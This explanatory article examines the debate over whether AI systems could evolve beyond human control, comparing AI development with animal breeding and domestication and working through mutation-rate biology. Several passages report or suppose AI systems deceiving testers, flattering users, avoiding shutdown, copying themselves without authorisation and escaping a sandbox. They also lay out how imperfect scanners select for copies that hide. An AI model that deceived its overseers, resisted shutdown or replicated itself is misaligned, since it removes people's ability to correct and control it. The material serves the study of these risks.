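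The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, compares AI development with animal breeding in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. People can breed animals for thousands of years without losing control of their evolution, because breeders have selected for traits that do not affect that control. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at getting out of the field. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could make a system better at deceiving them. *Evolving AI* (2026) adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

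Breeders also have to judge a complex AI system mostly by its behaviour. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the developer then released it and users gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail disastrously about ten times a day.

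The supposed conflict between ability and control is harder to judge. A more capable system might deceive people better, but it might also understand instructions better, and developers can select for obedience as well as intelligence. Cattle breeders never faced the problem in this form, so it cannot be resolved by comparison with cattle.

Müller and colleagues describe one way the breeder scenario could end. A system that can deceive people and act on its own gains leverage over them, which it may use to acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Once its copies vary and escape control, the open environment determines which ones spread. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

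People could also lose control of AI systems without any system escaping. When a model's weights are public, thousands of people can modify it, merge it with other models and release the results, and no single breeder sees the whole population. The Brighter Side reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider an ecosystem plausible partly because of such decentralised development. The systems would not need to deceive anyone, but people would still make the choices at each step, so it is less clear when breeding would give way to evolution outside human control.

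### How imperfect control selects for escape

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that allow escape. The summary gives the examples of bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics and pests to pesticides.

A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen in software. Suppose ten of a program's million copies have an inherited change that helps them hide from a scanner. The scanner deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the change. If the survivors multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again, about 5,000 will have the change.

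| After | Hidden copies as a share of the population |
| --- | --- |
| No sweeps | 0.001% |
| One sweep | 0.5% |
| Two sweeps | about 71% |
| Three sweeps | 99.9% |

Each sweep multiplies the ratio of hidden to ordinary copies by 500. A scanner that deleted only 90% of the ordinary copies would multiply it by 5. In this sense, strict but imperfect control selects most strongly for escape.

The calculation holds only if the hidden copies exist and the survivors have somewhere to multiply. Strict control makes both less likely, because a smaller population produces fewer new variants and may die out before a useful one appears. Antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria for decades and have still cured many infections. The claim is therefore right about which copies to expect if any survive, but it doesn't establish that any will.

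Something similar can happen when people test AI systems before copying them. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled populations of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test (a test of whether an AI system behaves as people intend) and a separate value for its real effect. In the simulation, repeated testing could spread deceptive beliefs through the whole population. Eicher built the gap between score and effect into the model, so the results can't be used to estimate how wide that gap is in real AI systems.

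### Danger before human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at every cognitive task. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolvable AI might be dangerous "long before" such AI exists, as quoted by the philosopher Maarten Boudry in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry agrees that truly feral AI would be dangerous but thinks the three overstate how close it is.

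Their main example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of much cleverer animals in ways that help it spread. People also have weaknesses, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for affection, and a program could exploit these without understanding them. Great harm doesn't require hostility either: cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life.

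These examples show that a replicator can be dangerous without being clever. They don't show how long a program would take to evolve such an effect, and evolution had a very long time to produce rabies. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research presents a more general argument that AI and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator will sooner or later take what people need to survive. This assumes that nothing else stops its growth first, and The Brighter Side reports that the paper lists self-maintenance as a threshold AI has not crossed.

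### Why competition might loosen control

In the breeder scenario, developers could refuse to copy any system they did not trust. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already argued that competition would make this difficult. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will lose business to one that doesn't, and an army that keeps people in charge may lose to a faster one. Even if some developers build safe systems, others will build less safe ones that outcompete them.

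Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He argues that AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, which does not require reproduction in the ordinary sense. Some systems will spread more than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off. He supports these claims well, and much of what he describes is already true of commercial software.

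From here he concludes that evolution by natural selection is certain and that only its intensity remains in question. He appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the difference in z between the individual and its copies. A bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

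In a population where half the AI systems are deceptive (z = 1), half are honest (z = 0), and copies always resemble their parents, the second term is zero. If each deceptive system leaves three copies and each honest one leaves one, the deceptive share rises from 50% to 75%. If testers catch most of the deceptive systems, so that each leaves one copy and each honest system leaves three, the share falls to 25%. The equation holds in both cases. Lewontin's conditions can guarantee that a population evolves, but they don't determine whether it becomes more or less deceptive.

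Hendrycks therefore needs a separate argument that selection will favour selfishness. He uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. His best example compares an AI with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has every option the first has and more, so it should do at least as well. This is persuasive if the AI's owners care only about results and the AI judges the risks correctly, but less so if customers and courts punish the owners when it gets caught.

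He also considers why selection might favour kindness to people, and rejects the main reasons:

- **Reciprocity.** Animals help those who can help them in return, but people may have little to offer a much more capable AI.
- **Kinship.** A gene for helping relatives can spread when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. People and AI systems share almost no inherited information, so the left side is close to zero. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion is right.)
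- **Group selection.** Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't, but a group made up only of AI systems might beat a mixed one.

All three answers assume that AI systems no longer need people. As long as people own the computers and decide which systems to run, pleasing them is a very good way for a system to get copied. Hendrycks replies that a system can also spread by appearing useful without being so, or by making itself hard to remove.

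He supports the claim that competition has already weakened control with the history of the field. In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, performed far better and were much harder to understand. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they kept selecting systems they believed to be dangerous.

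Hendrycks chooses not to distinguish natural from artificial selection. If a company picks an AI because it is more competitive, he is willing to call that natural selection, since the market left the company little choice. But the AI would still stop spreading if companies stopped copying it. A self-sustaining lineage would arise only later, once AI systems ran the projects that produced new AI systems. Hendrycks describes that stage mainly in a story he labels speculative.

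### A market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) later tested part of this reasoning in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of twenty agents that all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for giving any answer. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The model then made a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

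In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. The team also ran populations with no market, removing and copying agents at random. It ran each version ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
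| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No market | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the populations with no market, accuracy appeared to rise without any selection, though not by a statistically significant amount. This may be because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them, which would be an effect of the second term of the Price equation. Selection in the token market was strong enough to make accuracy fall instead.

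The token market rewarded short answers rather than wrong ones, but the model makes more mistakes when it does not write out its working. By the end, some prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because the team never told them the payment rules or gave them feedback.

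The result supports Hendrycks's claim that harmful traits can spread without harmful intentions. It is also a small example of what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear from breeding, where selection for one trait changes another that nobody was monitoring. "Selfish" is a strained description of an agent that gives quick, bad answers, and the experiment fits the title of a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. However, the team's software did all the copying, and the market with fines shows that a buyer who checks the answers can easily reverse the outcome.

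### Measuring whether a system could evolve

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Regulators would first have to know which systems are capable of evolving. In a letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look for a working evolutionary loop in the whole system around a model. It would examine five properties:

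1. whether the system can replicate or start new instances of itself without a person;
2. whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions;
3. whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting itself, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools;
4. whether anything selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, profit or success at avoiding detection;
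5. whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

The market experiment shows how such an assessment might go. Its prompts persisted, varied and underwent selection, so it had the second, third and fourth properties. But the agents could not create new agents and could only answer arithmetic problems. An ordinary test of the model would not have detected the evolution, because the model's weights never changed.

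Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory, adapter and merged model came from. A system could be released only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, ran in an isolated environment, and passed shutdown tests chosen in advance. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

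These are mostly rules about what a system may do, and the letter gives no scale for the five properties. It doesn't specify how many generations a change must persist to count as heritable, or how much faster one variant must spread than another. Researchers could measure both in a test population. A comparison group without selection, like the one in the market experiment, would help them tell selection from bias in the copying. Enforcement would be harder for models with public weights, because a developer can revoke a signature but can't make a computer's owner check it.

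## The view that software evolves only as a bred population

AI models meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, as do domesticated animals such as poodles. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are much more like poodles than wolves. People decide which systems to build, keep and copy, so the systems evolve as a bred population, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why such a population should become selfish or hungry for power by default. Their paper was a response to Hendrycks and drew a later reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

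### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich rely on Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). As O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains, Godfrey-Smith thought that short lists of conditions like Lewontin's try to do two jobs at once. They try to cover every genuine case of natural selection, and they try to describe a mechanism that is easy to follow. Instead of asking whether a population meets the conditions, he placed it on several scales, which together make up a "Darwinian space". He named five, and called the list "obviously incomplete":

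- fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents;
- abundance of variation;
- competition, or how far one individual's reproduction comes at the expense of another's;
- continuity, or whether small changes to an individual make only small differences to its fitness;
- dependence on intrinsic character, or how far success comes from an individual's own features and not from luck or location.

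A very low value on one scale can keep adaptations from building up even if the others are high. If fidelity is too low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. If continuity is too low, the population gets stuck because every small change makes things worse. If success is mostly luck, the mix of variants drifts at random.

A population can also become less Darwinian over time, which Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinizing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett singled out this idea in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. The cells of an animal's body, for example, descend from free-living cells that competed with one another. Now a cell's chance of contributing to the next generation depends mainly on whether it is in the reproductive organs, and the cells hardly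 compete unless they turn cancerous.

Boudry and Friederich add two scales that matter for technology. The first is how much individuals inherit from sources other than their parents. Bacteria pick up genes from other lineages, and companies constantly borrow ideas from competitors. The second, which they consider the most important, is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can choose which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of results matters more, since even random changes will end up serving a selector who knows what to look for.

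Their remarks, together with what biologists know about dogs, support a rough comparison:

| | Wild animals | Dogs | Commercial software | Current AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of variants | Mutation and recombination | The same, with some matings arranged by breeders | Programmers' changes | Developers' changes to design, data and training |
| Inheritance | From parents | From parents | From earlier versions and rivals | From earlier versions, published research and shared code |
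| Size of changes | Mostly small | Mostly small | Small, or a complete redesign | Small, or a complete redesign |
| What decides success | Survival and mating | Breeders' choices, or survival around people | Sales and managers' decisions | Developers' tests, sales and regulation |
| Who controls reproduction | The animals | Breeders for some, the dogs themselves for most | People | People |

All four populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but software and AI models are a long way from wild animals in every row.

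It would be hard to turn such a table into a score. O'Connor points out that fidelity can differ from trait to trait within one population, so a single number may leave out what matters. This is also true of AI systems, where a model's weights are copied without error but the prompt that steers it may change every day. Godfrey-Smith replies that the space is meant as an aid to thinking, and that "high" and "low" may be the only values anyone can assign. Those values are enough to call the evolution of AI a marginal case, but not to tell when it would stop being marginal, which Rana and Singh think regulators need to know.

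### Who controls reproduction

Biologists most often call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich use the same test for software. Domestication comes in degrees, and many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. A population that escapes human control and breeds on its own has gone feral. By this test GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because GPT-5 did not arise from slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that then competed in the wild.

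Boudry and Friederich chose this test because they see a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and predicts selfish AI because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. But the animals that support this prediction evolved without anyone choosing which of them would breed. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding. Whether a population becomes selfish therefore depends on who selects and what they want.

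A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal while keeping complete control over which ones it copied.

One could still call a cocker spaniel's genes selfish and say that they manipulated breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich say that this isn't strictly wrong but explains nothing, because the breeders' taste for floppy ears already accounts for the result. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes a harder example from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who ask "who was controlling whom" when people bred cannabis to contain more of its main drug. Boudry answers that the purposes are still human ones. That is true of the growers, but a regular user who would like to stop might reasonably want an explanation that starts with the plant's effect on people.

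Some biologists reject human control as the test of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that 76% to 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. They call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that people create. Under this definition, even cats that choose their own mates are domestic. In a study that ran camera traps for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, cats appeared only at farms still in use.

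By this definition all software is domestic, even a worm that nobody controls, because it runs only on machines that people build and power. A feral AI would be much like a street dog, which has no breeder but lives on what people leave behind. A population that depends on people can still be hard to remove. Free-living pigs, dogs and cats thrive despite intensive efforts to cull or sterilise them, and the pigs alone do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States.

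The biologists' history of domestication also makes it harder to separate breeding from blind selection. Dry rice farming attracted the red junglefowl from which chickens descend, and more than 500 years passed before people made the birds part of their diet. The rice fields selected among the birds long before anybody bred them for meat. Similarly, an environment that people built could favour software traits that nobody chose, even if people did all the copying.

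### Docility under competition

Hendrycks would say that the breeders of AI are not free to choose, because a company that insists on docile systems will lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich agree that competition is real, but think its effect depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than nearly any other source, although critics once predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards.

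The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, in which fines for wrong answers made agents more accurate, supports them on this point.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor fails, but a system that does almost anything can fail in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than the inside of a neural network. Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference would make AI selfish, because a system with many uses has to satisfy many different testers, and breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

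These replies are fair about selfishness, but the comparison with aviation has another weakness. A plane crash is public, and it kills the airline's own customers. If an AI system mainly harms people who did not buy it, or if nobody can trace the harm to it, competition gives the developer much less reason to fix it.

Boudry later added the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes code and rents servers has abilities that would help it avoid control, so we would need separate evidence that it would obey.

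### What machine learning selects

The engineer Eric Drexler independently reached similar conclusions by looking at how developers train AI. His 2025 essay *The Resource Frame*, first titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives". In nature, whole organisms survive or die. Every ancestor of a living animal kept itself alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is built into everything the animal does.

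In machine learning, Drexler argues, selection acts on parts and methods:

- parameters, meaning a model's weights, which training adjusts to reduce its errors;
- architectures, the designs that determine how those numbers work together;
- training procedures, which developers keep if they reliably produce useful models;
- training data, which developers choose for the behaviour it leads to.

The usual method of adjusting parameters, gradient descent, shows how different this is from a struggle to survive. In its simplest form, each step is

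θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, L(θ) measures its error on the training tasks, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times, usually on a single model. It uses the errors of a poor intermediate version to calculate the next step, whereas an organism that dies without offspring leaves nothing to build on. If L measures only the model's error in predicting text, the calculation does not reward the model for staying switched on or copying itself.

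Drexler also doubts that there is always a single thing that could try to survive. One AI product may use dozens of models for a task and drop them when the task is done. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system share updates based on what all of them have encountered. Knowledge carries over from one version to the next without any individual system having to last.

Drexler's claim is about defaults, and he names several exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, so they can imitate people pursuing those aims when the context calls for it. Training by reward in an interactive environment can also produce goal-directed behaviour, as can a design that keeps a goal in place over time. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing jobs that take many hours. An agent that avoids interruptions will finish more of them, so training could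 teach it to avoid being switched off even though developers never reward survival itself. This would not be evolution, but a later version that copied itself could benefit from already having this behaviour.

Selection among whole systems does happen after training. Companies keep some models and retire others, and users choose which ones to download. Drexler acknowledges this and compares it to animal breeding, because these choices favour systems that people find useful and pleasing.

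He also argues that the burden of proof is on those who expect dangerous agency from every sufficiently capable AI, because a single safe design would prove them wrong. This argument works against a claim about all AI, but it does little to answer the fear that some AI will start to evolve, because one badly designed or deliberately released system could be enough.

### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that feral AI would be dangerous. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to preserve themselves and would resist being switched off. They would then be selfish in the ordinary sense of wanting to go on existing, whatever their designers wanted. Boudry thinks somebody will plausibly release self-copying AI at some point, by accident or out of malice,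 and he supports a ban on releasing it.

He doesn't expect this to end the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and defenders have held computer viruses in check for decades, so he expects a long arms race in which obedient AI systems hunt the feral ones. But a parasite can kill a great many of its hosts without wiping out the species.

Boudry and Friederich add that an AI system beyond human control might plan its own improvements, much as engineers plan the next version of a product, rather than evolve blindly. They suggest that intelligence has been gradually displacing natural selection for centuries, and that a far more intelligent AI would have no reason to leave its own development to chance. But selection among such systems would continue even if each planned its own improvements. If ten self-improving systems made different plans, those whose plans led to more copies would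 become more common, whether or not any of them had aimed at that.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

In his letter *Domesticated, not feral*, published in *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry called the claim that AI was close to dangerous evolution "overstated". The letter condensed arguments from *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which had appeared in Quillette in May. Müller and colleagues replied in *PNAS*, and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*

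Part of the dispute concerns models with public weights. In their original paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that when thousands of people copy and modify a model, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replied that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, who wanted different things and often selected without thinking about it. He argued that such varied aims make AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type. The reply in *PNAS* did not address this argument. But one escaped lineage would be enough to create the danger, even without convergence, and more breeders mean more chances for a careless or malicious one to let a lineage escape.

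They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think techniques of this kind are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of coding problems that people chose. He is right that this is breeding, but it selects for the ability to modify software, including the agent's own, and that ability would be useful to an escaped system.

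Müller and colleagues still argue that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and "not without risk", but says that all breeders were in the same position until genetic engineering. He does not answer the point about rare failures. Unlike a hidden defect in a single dog, a defect in a model is present in every copy, and millions of people may be using those copies when something triggers it.

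Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread if the trick works. He says a deployed model gains no such advantage, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

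This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because developers retrain models they catch deceiving. By that reasoning, a model that deceives without being caught must be fitter than one that is caught. A person who acts on false information is also worse off whether or not the model had anything to gain.

Boudry's better point is that a Darwinian story would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on, while developers failed to stop them. Müller and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened outside simulations. Boudry's evidence that breeding works is that newer models score better on alignment tests, but a system good at deceiving its testers would also score well.

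Müller and colleagues also cite two studies of self-copying. In one, AI systems replicated without explicit instruction. In the other, they made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the target computers. Boudry mentions neither study in his answer, although both bear directly on his claim that AI has been under "total domestication" for its whole history. Readers commenting on his essay also raised the case of an agent running OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of these cases amounts to evolution, but Boudry's test is control of reproduction, and in these cases that control failed or could fail.

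The last disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. In the original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people had known the possible routes to a new pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly. They also cited the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm.

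Boudry replied that this principle ignores the harm of going without a technology. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which led to many deaths from air pollution. He accepts an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, so the remaining disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is, and neither side gives an estimate. He also doubts that anyone could have foreseen every route to the pandemic, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to foresee. If so, it is also hard to be confident that none of them is close.

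### Traits that breeders did not want

Breeders have often produced traits they did not want, even when they fully controlled reproduction. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Domestication itself has also caused harm, apart from any trait under selection. Lord and colleagues report that measles most likely began as a cattle virus that spread to people, which did not require the cattle to go feral.

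The potatoes show that controlling reproduction is not the same as controlling the result. A grower can destroy a poisonous variety because people who eat it fall ill, but a trait that people enjoy is much harder to correct.

Drexler's main worry about AI is that selection will produce systems that are extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, at the expense of people's judgement and independence. Social media companies already select algorithms for engagement. He blames these algorithms for addiction and polarisation, and thinks they did exactly what their developers selected them to do.

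A small case of this occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and later concluded that this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, as a breeder would, but only because the flattery was so obvious that people complained. Milder flattery might have kept earning good ratings, and the next model would have inherited it.

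## Whether copied software varies in ways selection can build on

Breeders and open environments can select only among variants that already exist. In living things, new variants come from errors in copying genes and from mixing genes between individuals. But computer engineers have worked for decades to eliminate copying errors. A self-copying program might therefore spread to millions of machines without adapting to them, and any copies that did change might stop working.

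### Copying errors in viruses, bacteria and files

RNA viruses, such as influenza and HIV, make many copying errors. *Variation in RNA Virus Mutation Rates across Host Cells* (Combe and Sanjuán, 2014) gives a range of 10^−6 to 10^−4 errors per nucleotide (a letter of RNA) in each round of copying. *Mutation Rates, Mutation Frequencies, and Proofreading-Repair Activities in RNA Virus Genetics* (Domingo, García-Crespo and colleagues, 2021) puts the upper end at 10^−3. At a rate of 10^−4, a virus with 10,000 nucleotides makes one error per copy on average. An infected host can contain as many as 10^12 viral genomes, according to *Viral quasispecies* (Domingo and Perales, 2019). A genome of 10,000 nucleotides has only 30,000 possible single changes, so nearly every change that the virus can survive will be present in such a host.

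Bacteria copy their DNA far more accurately. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports 8.9 × 10^−11 errors per base pair per generation in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, based on 19 genomes from a 40,000-generation experiment. The bacterium has about 4.6 million base pairs, so roughly one new cell in 2,400 has an error. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of two heat-evolved Escherichia coli strains* uses a range of 0.00046 to 0.0046 errors per genome, from about the same rate to about ten times higher.

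Software can check a copied file with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and copy the file again if the checksums do not match. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion (2^32). If one copy in a million contained an error before the check, about one in 4 × 10^15 would contain an undetected error after it. With a 256-bit checksum, the figure would be about one in 10^83.

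| | RNA virus | *E. coli* | File with a 32-bit checksum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New errors per copy | about 1 | 0.0004 | 2 × 10^−16 |
| Time to make a copy | hours | 20 minutes at best | a fraction of a second |
| Population | up to 10^12 in one host | about 10^9 in a millilitre of culture | as many as memory allows |

Software can reproduce much faster than bacteria. The 40,000 generations of *E. coli* took about twenty years, and a program that copied itself a thousand times a second would reach that number in 40 seconds. But a billion *E. coli* cells produce about 400,000 new mutants every generation, while a billion checked copies of a program would need about four million generations to produce one mutant.

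Life has also had much longer. It is about 3.5 billion years old, and electronic computers have existed for about eighty years.

### Too many errors

Above a certain mutation rate, called the error threshold, selection cannot preserve a sequence of a given length, because errors destroy good copies faster than selection can multiply them. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked this out in 1971 for the first self-copying molecules. Suppose a sequence has L symbols, and each has a chance u of changing when the sequence copies itself.

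1. A copy is perfect only if all L symbols are right. The chance of this is (1 − u)^L.
2. Suppose the best sequence makes σ copies in the time its rivals take to make one. On average, σ(1 − u)^L of these copies are perfect.
3. The best sequence lasts only if its perfect copies multiply faster than its rivals do, so σ(1 − u)^L must be greater than 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives L < ln(σ) / −ln(1 − u). When u is small, −ln(1 − u) is almost equal to u.

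The maximum length is therefore

L_max ≈ ln(σ) / u

This simple version assumes that all the rivals copy themselves equally fast and that errors never turn a rival back into the best sequence.

The BFF soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had a mutation rate of 0.024%. Their paper does not state the unit, but the figure probably means each byte's chance of changing in each epoch. For 64-byte programs, that is about one change per epoch for every 65 programs. Cicala and colleagues, who based their soup on the earlier one, state a rate of one change for every 64 programs.

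If an epoch counts as one round of copying, u = 0.00024. If the best program copies itself twice as fast as its rivals, σ = 2 and ln(σ) = 0.693, so the maximum length is 0.693 / 0.00024, or about 2,900 bytes, roughly a page of plain text. A program of 10,000 bytes would copy itself perfectly only 9% of the time, and copying twice as fast would not make up for this. The soup's programs were about 1/45 of the maximum length, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that their experiments stayed far from this limit.

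A larger advantage raises the limit only slowly. If the best program copied itself ten times as fast as its rivals, the limit would be 9,600 bytes. Halving the error rate would double the limit.

Many RNA viruses are close to their limit. With u = 10^−4 and σ = 2, the maximum genome length is about 6,900 nucleotides, and RNA virus genomes range from 1,800 to 33,000. HIV is also near the limit in the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*. Domingo and Perales describe antiviral treatments that raise the mutation rate until the virus dies out. Coronaviruses, which have some of the longest genomes of any RNA virus, correct some of their copying errors, which makes copying about 15 times more accurate.

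Early life may have faced a problem because accurate copying needs complex machinery, which a short sequence cannot encode. Self-copying programs avoid this problem because computers already copy accurately.

### Too few errors

Ordinary software has the opposite problem because it is copied too accurately. For a one-megabyte program copied with a 32-bit checksum, u would be about 2 × 10^−22 and the maximum length about 3 × 10^21 bytes, far more than any computer can store. Copying errors wouldn't destroy such a program, but there would be almost no variation for selection to act on. If the program's environment changed, every copy would have the same weakness.

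A programmer could supply variation by making the program alter its copies, as Ray did with random mutations in Tierra. Without such a routine, copying errors alone could hardly drive the evolution of ordinary software, though they could drive the evolution of bacteria. New variants would have to come from elsewhere, such as people editing the code, other programs overwriting parts of it, or the program rewriting itself.

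### Whether code is too brittle to evolve

One wrong character can stop a program from running. The hand-written programs in Coreworld died out because they could not tolerate noise, and Ray designed Tierra's instruction set to tolerate mutation. These examples might suggest that ordinary code is too brittle to evolve.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how brittle software is. They made random changes to 22 programs, from simple sorting routines to widely used software such as the text-search tool grep. Each change copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece or swapped two, where a piece was a statement in the source code or a single instruction in the compiled program. The team changed only code that ran during the program's tests, because the tests would have missed any harm done elsewhere. They counted a change as harmless if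 the program still compiled and passed every test.

On average, 36.8% of the changes were harmless, and no program scored below 21.2%.

The tests for the sorting programs covered every instruction, and 26.7% of the changes to those programs were still harmless, so weak tests may have inflated these figures but probably don't fully explain them. The team also examined 35 altered versions of one sorting program by hand and found that all sorted correctly. Twelve printed their results with different spacing, ten changed internal values that made no difference to the result, and six did unnecessary work. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reports the same conclusion from a similar experiment with a different tool and programming language.

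Schulte and colleagues compare this with estimates that about 16% of mutations in fruit flies and 30% in hominids (humans and their closest relatives) have effectively no influence on fitness. These estimates leave out mutations that don't change what the gene produces. The measures differ, but they give no reason to think that software is much more fragile than an animal.

The experiment is less informative about copying errors. It only moved, repeated or removed pieces of valid code, whereas a copying error might flip a single bit, turning an instruction into a different or invalid one. The random changes in the soups are closer to copying errors, but the soups' languages were unusually tolerant of such changes.

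### Why harmless changes matter

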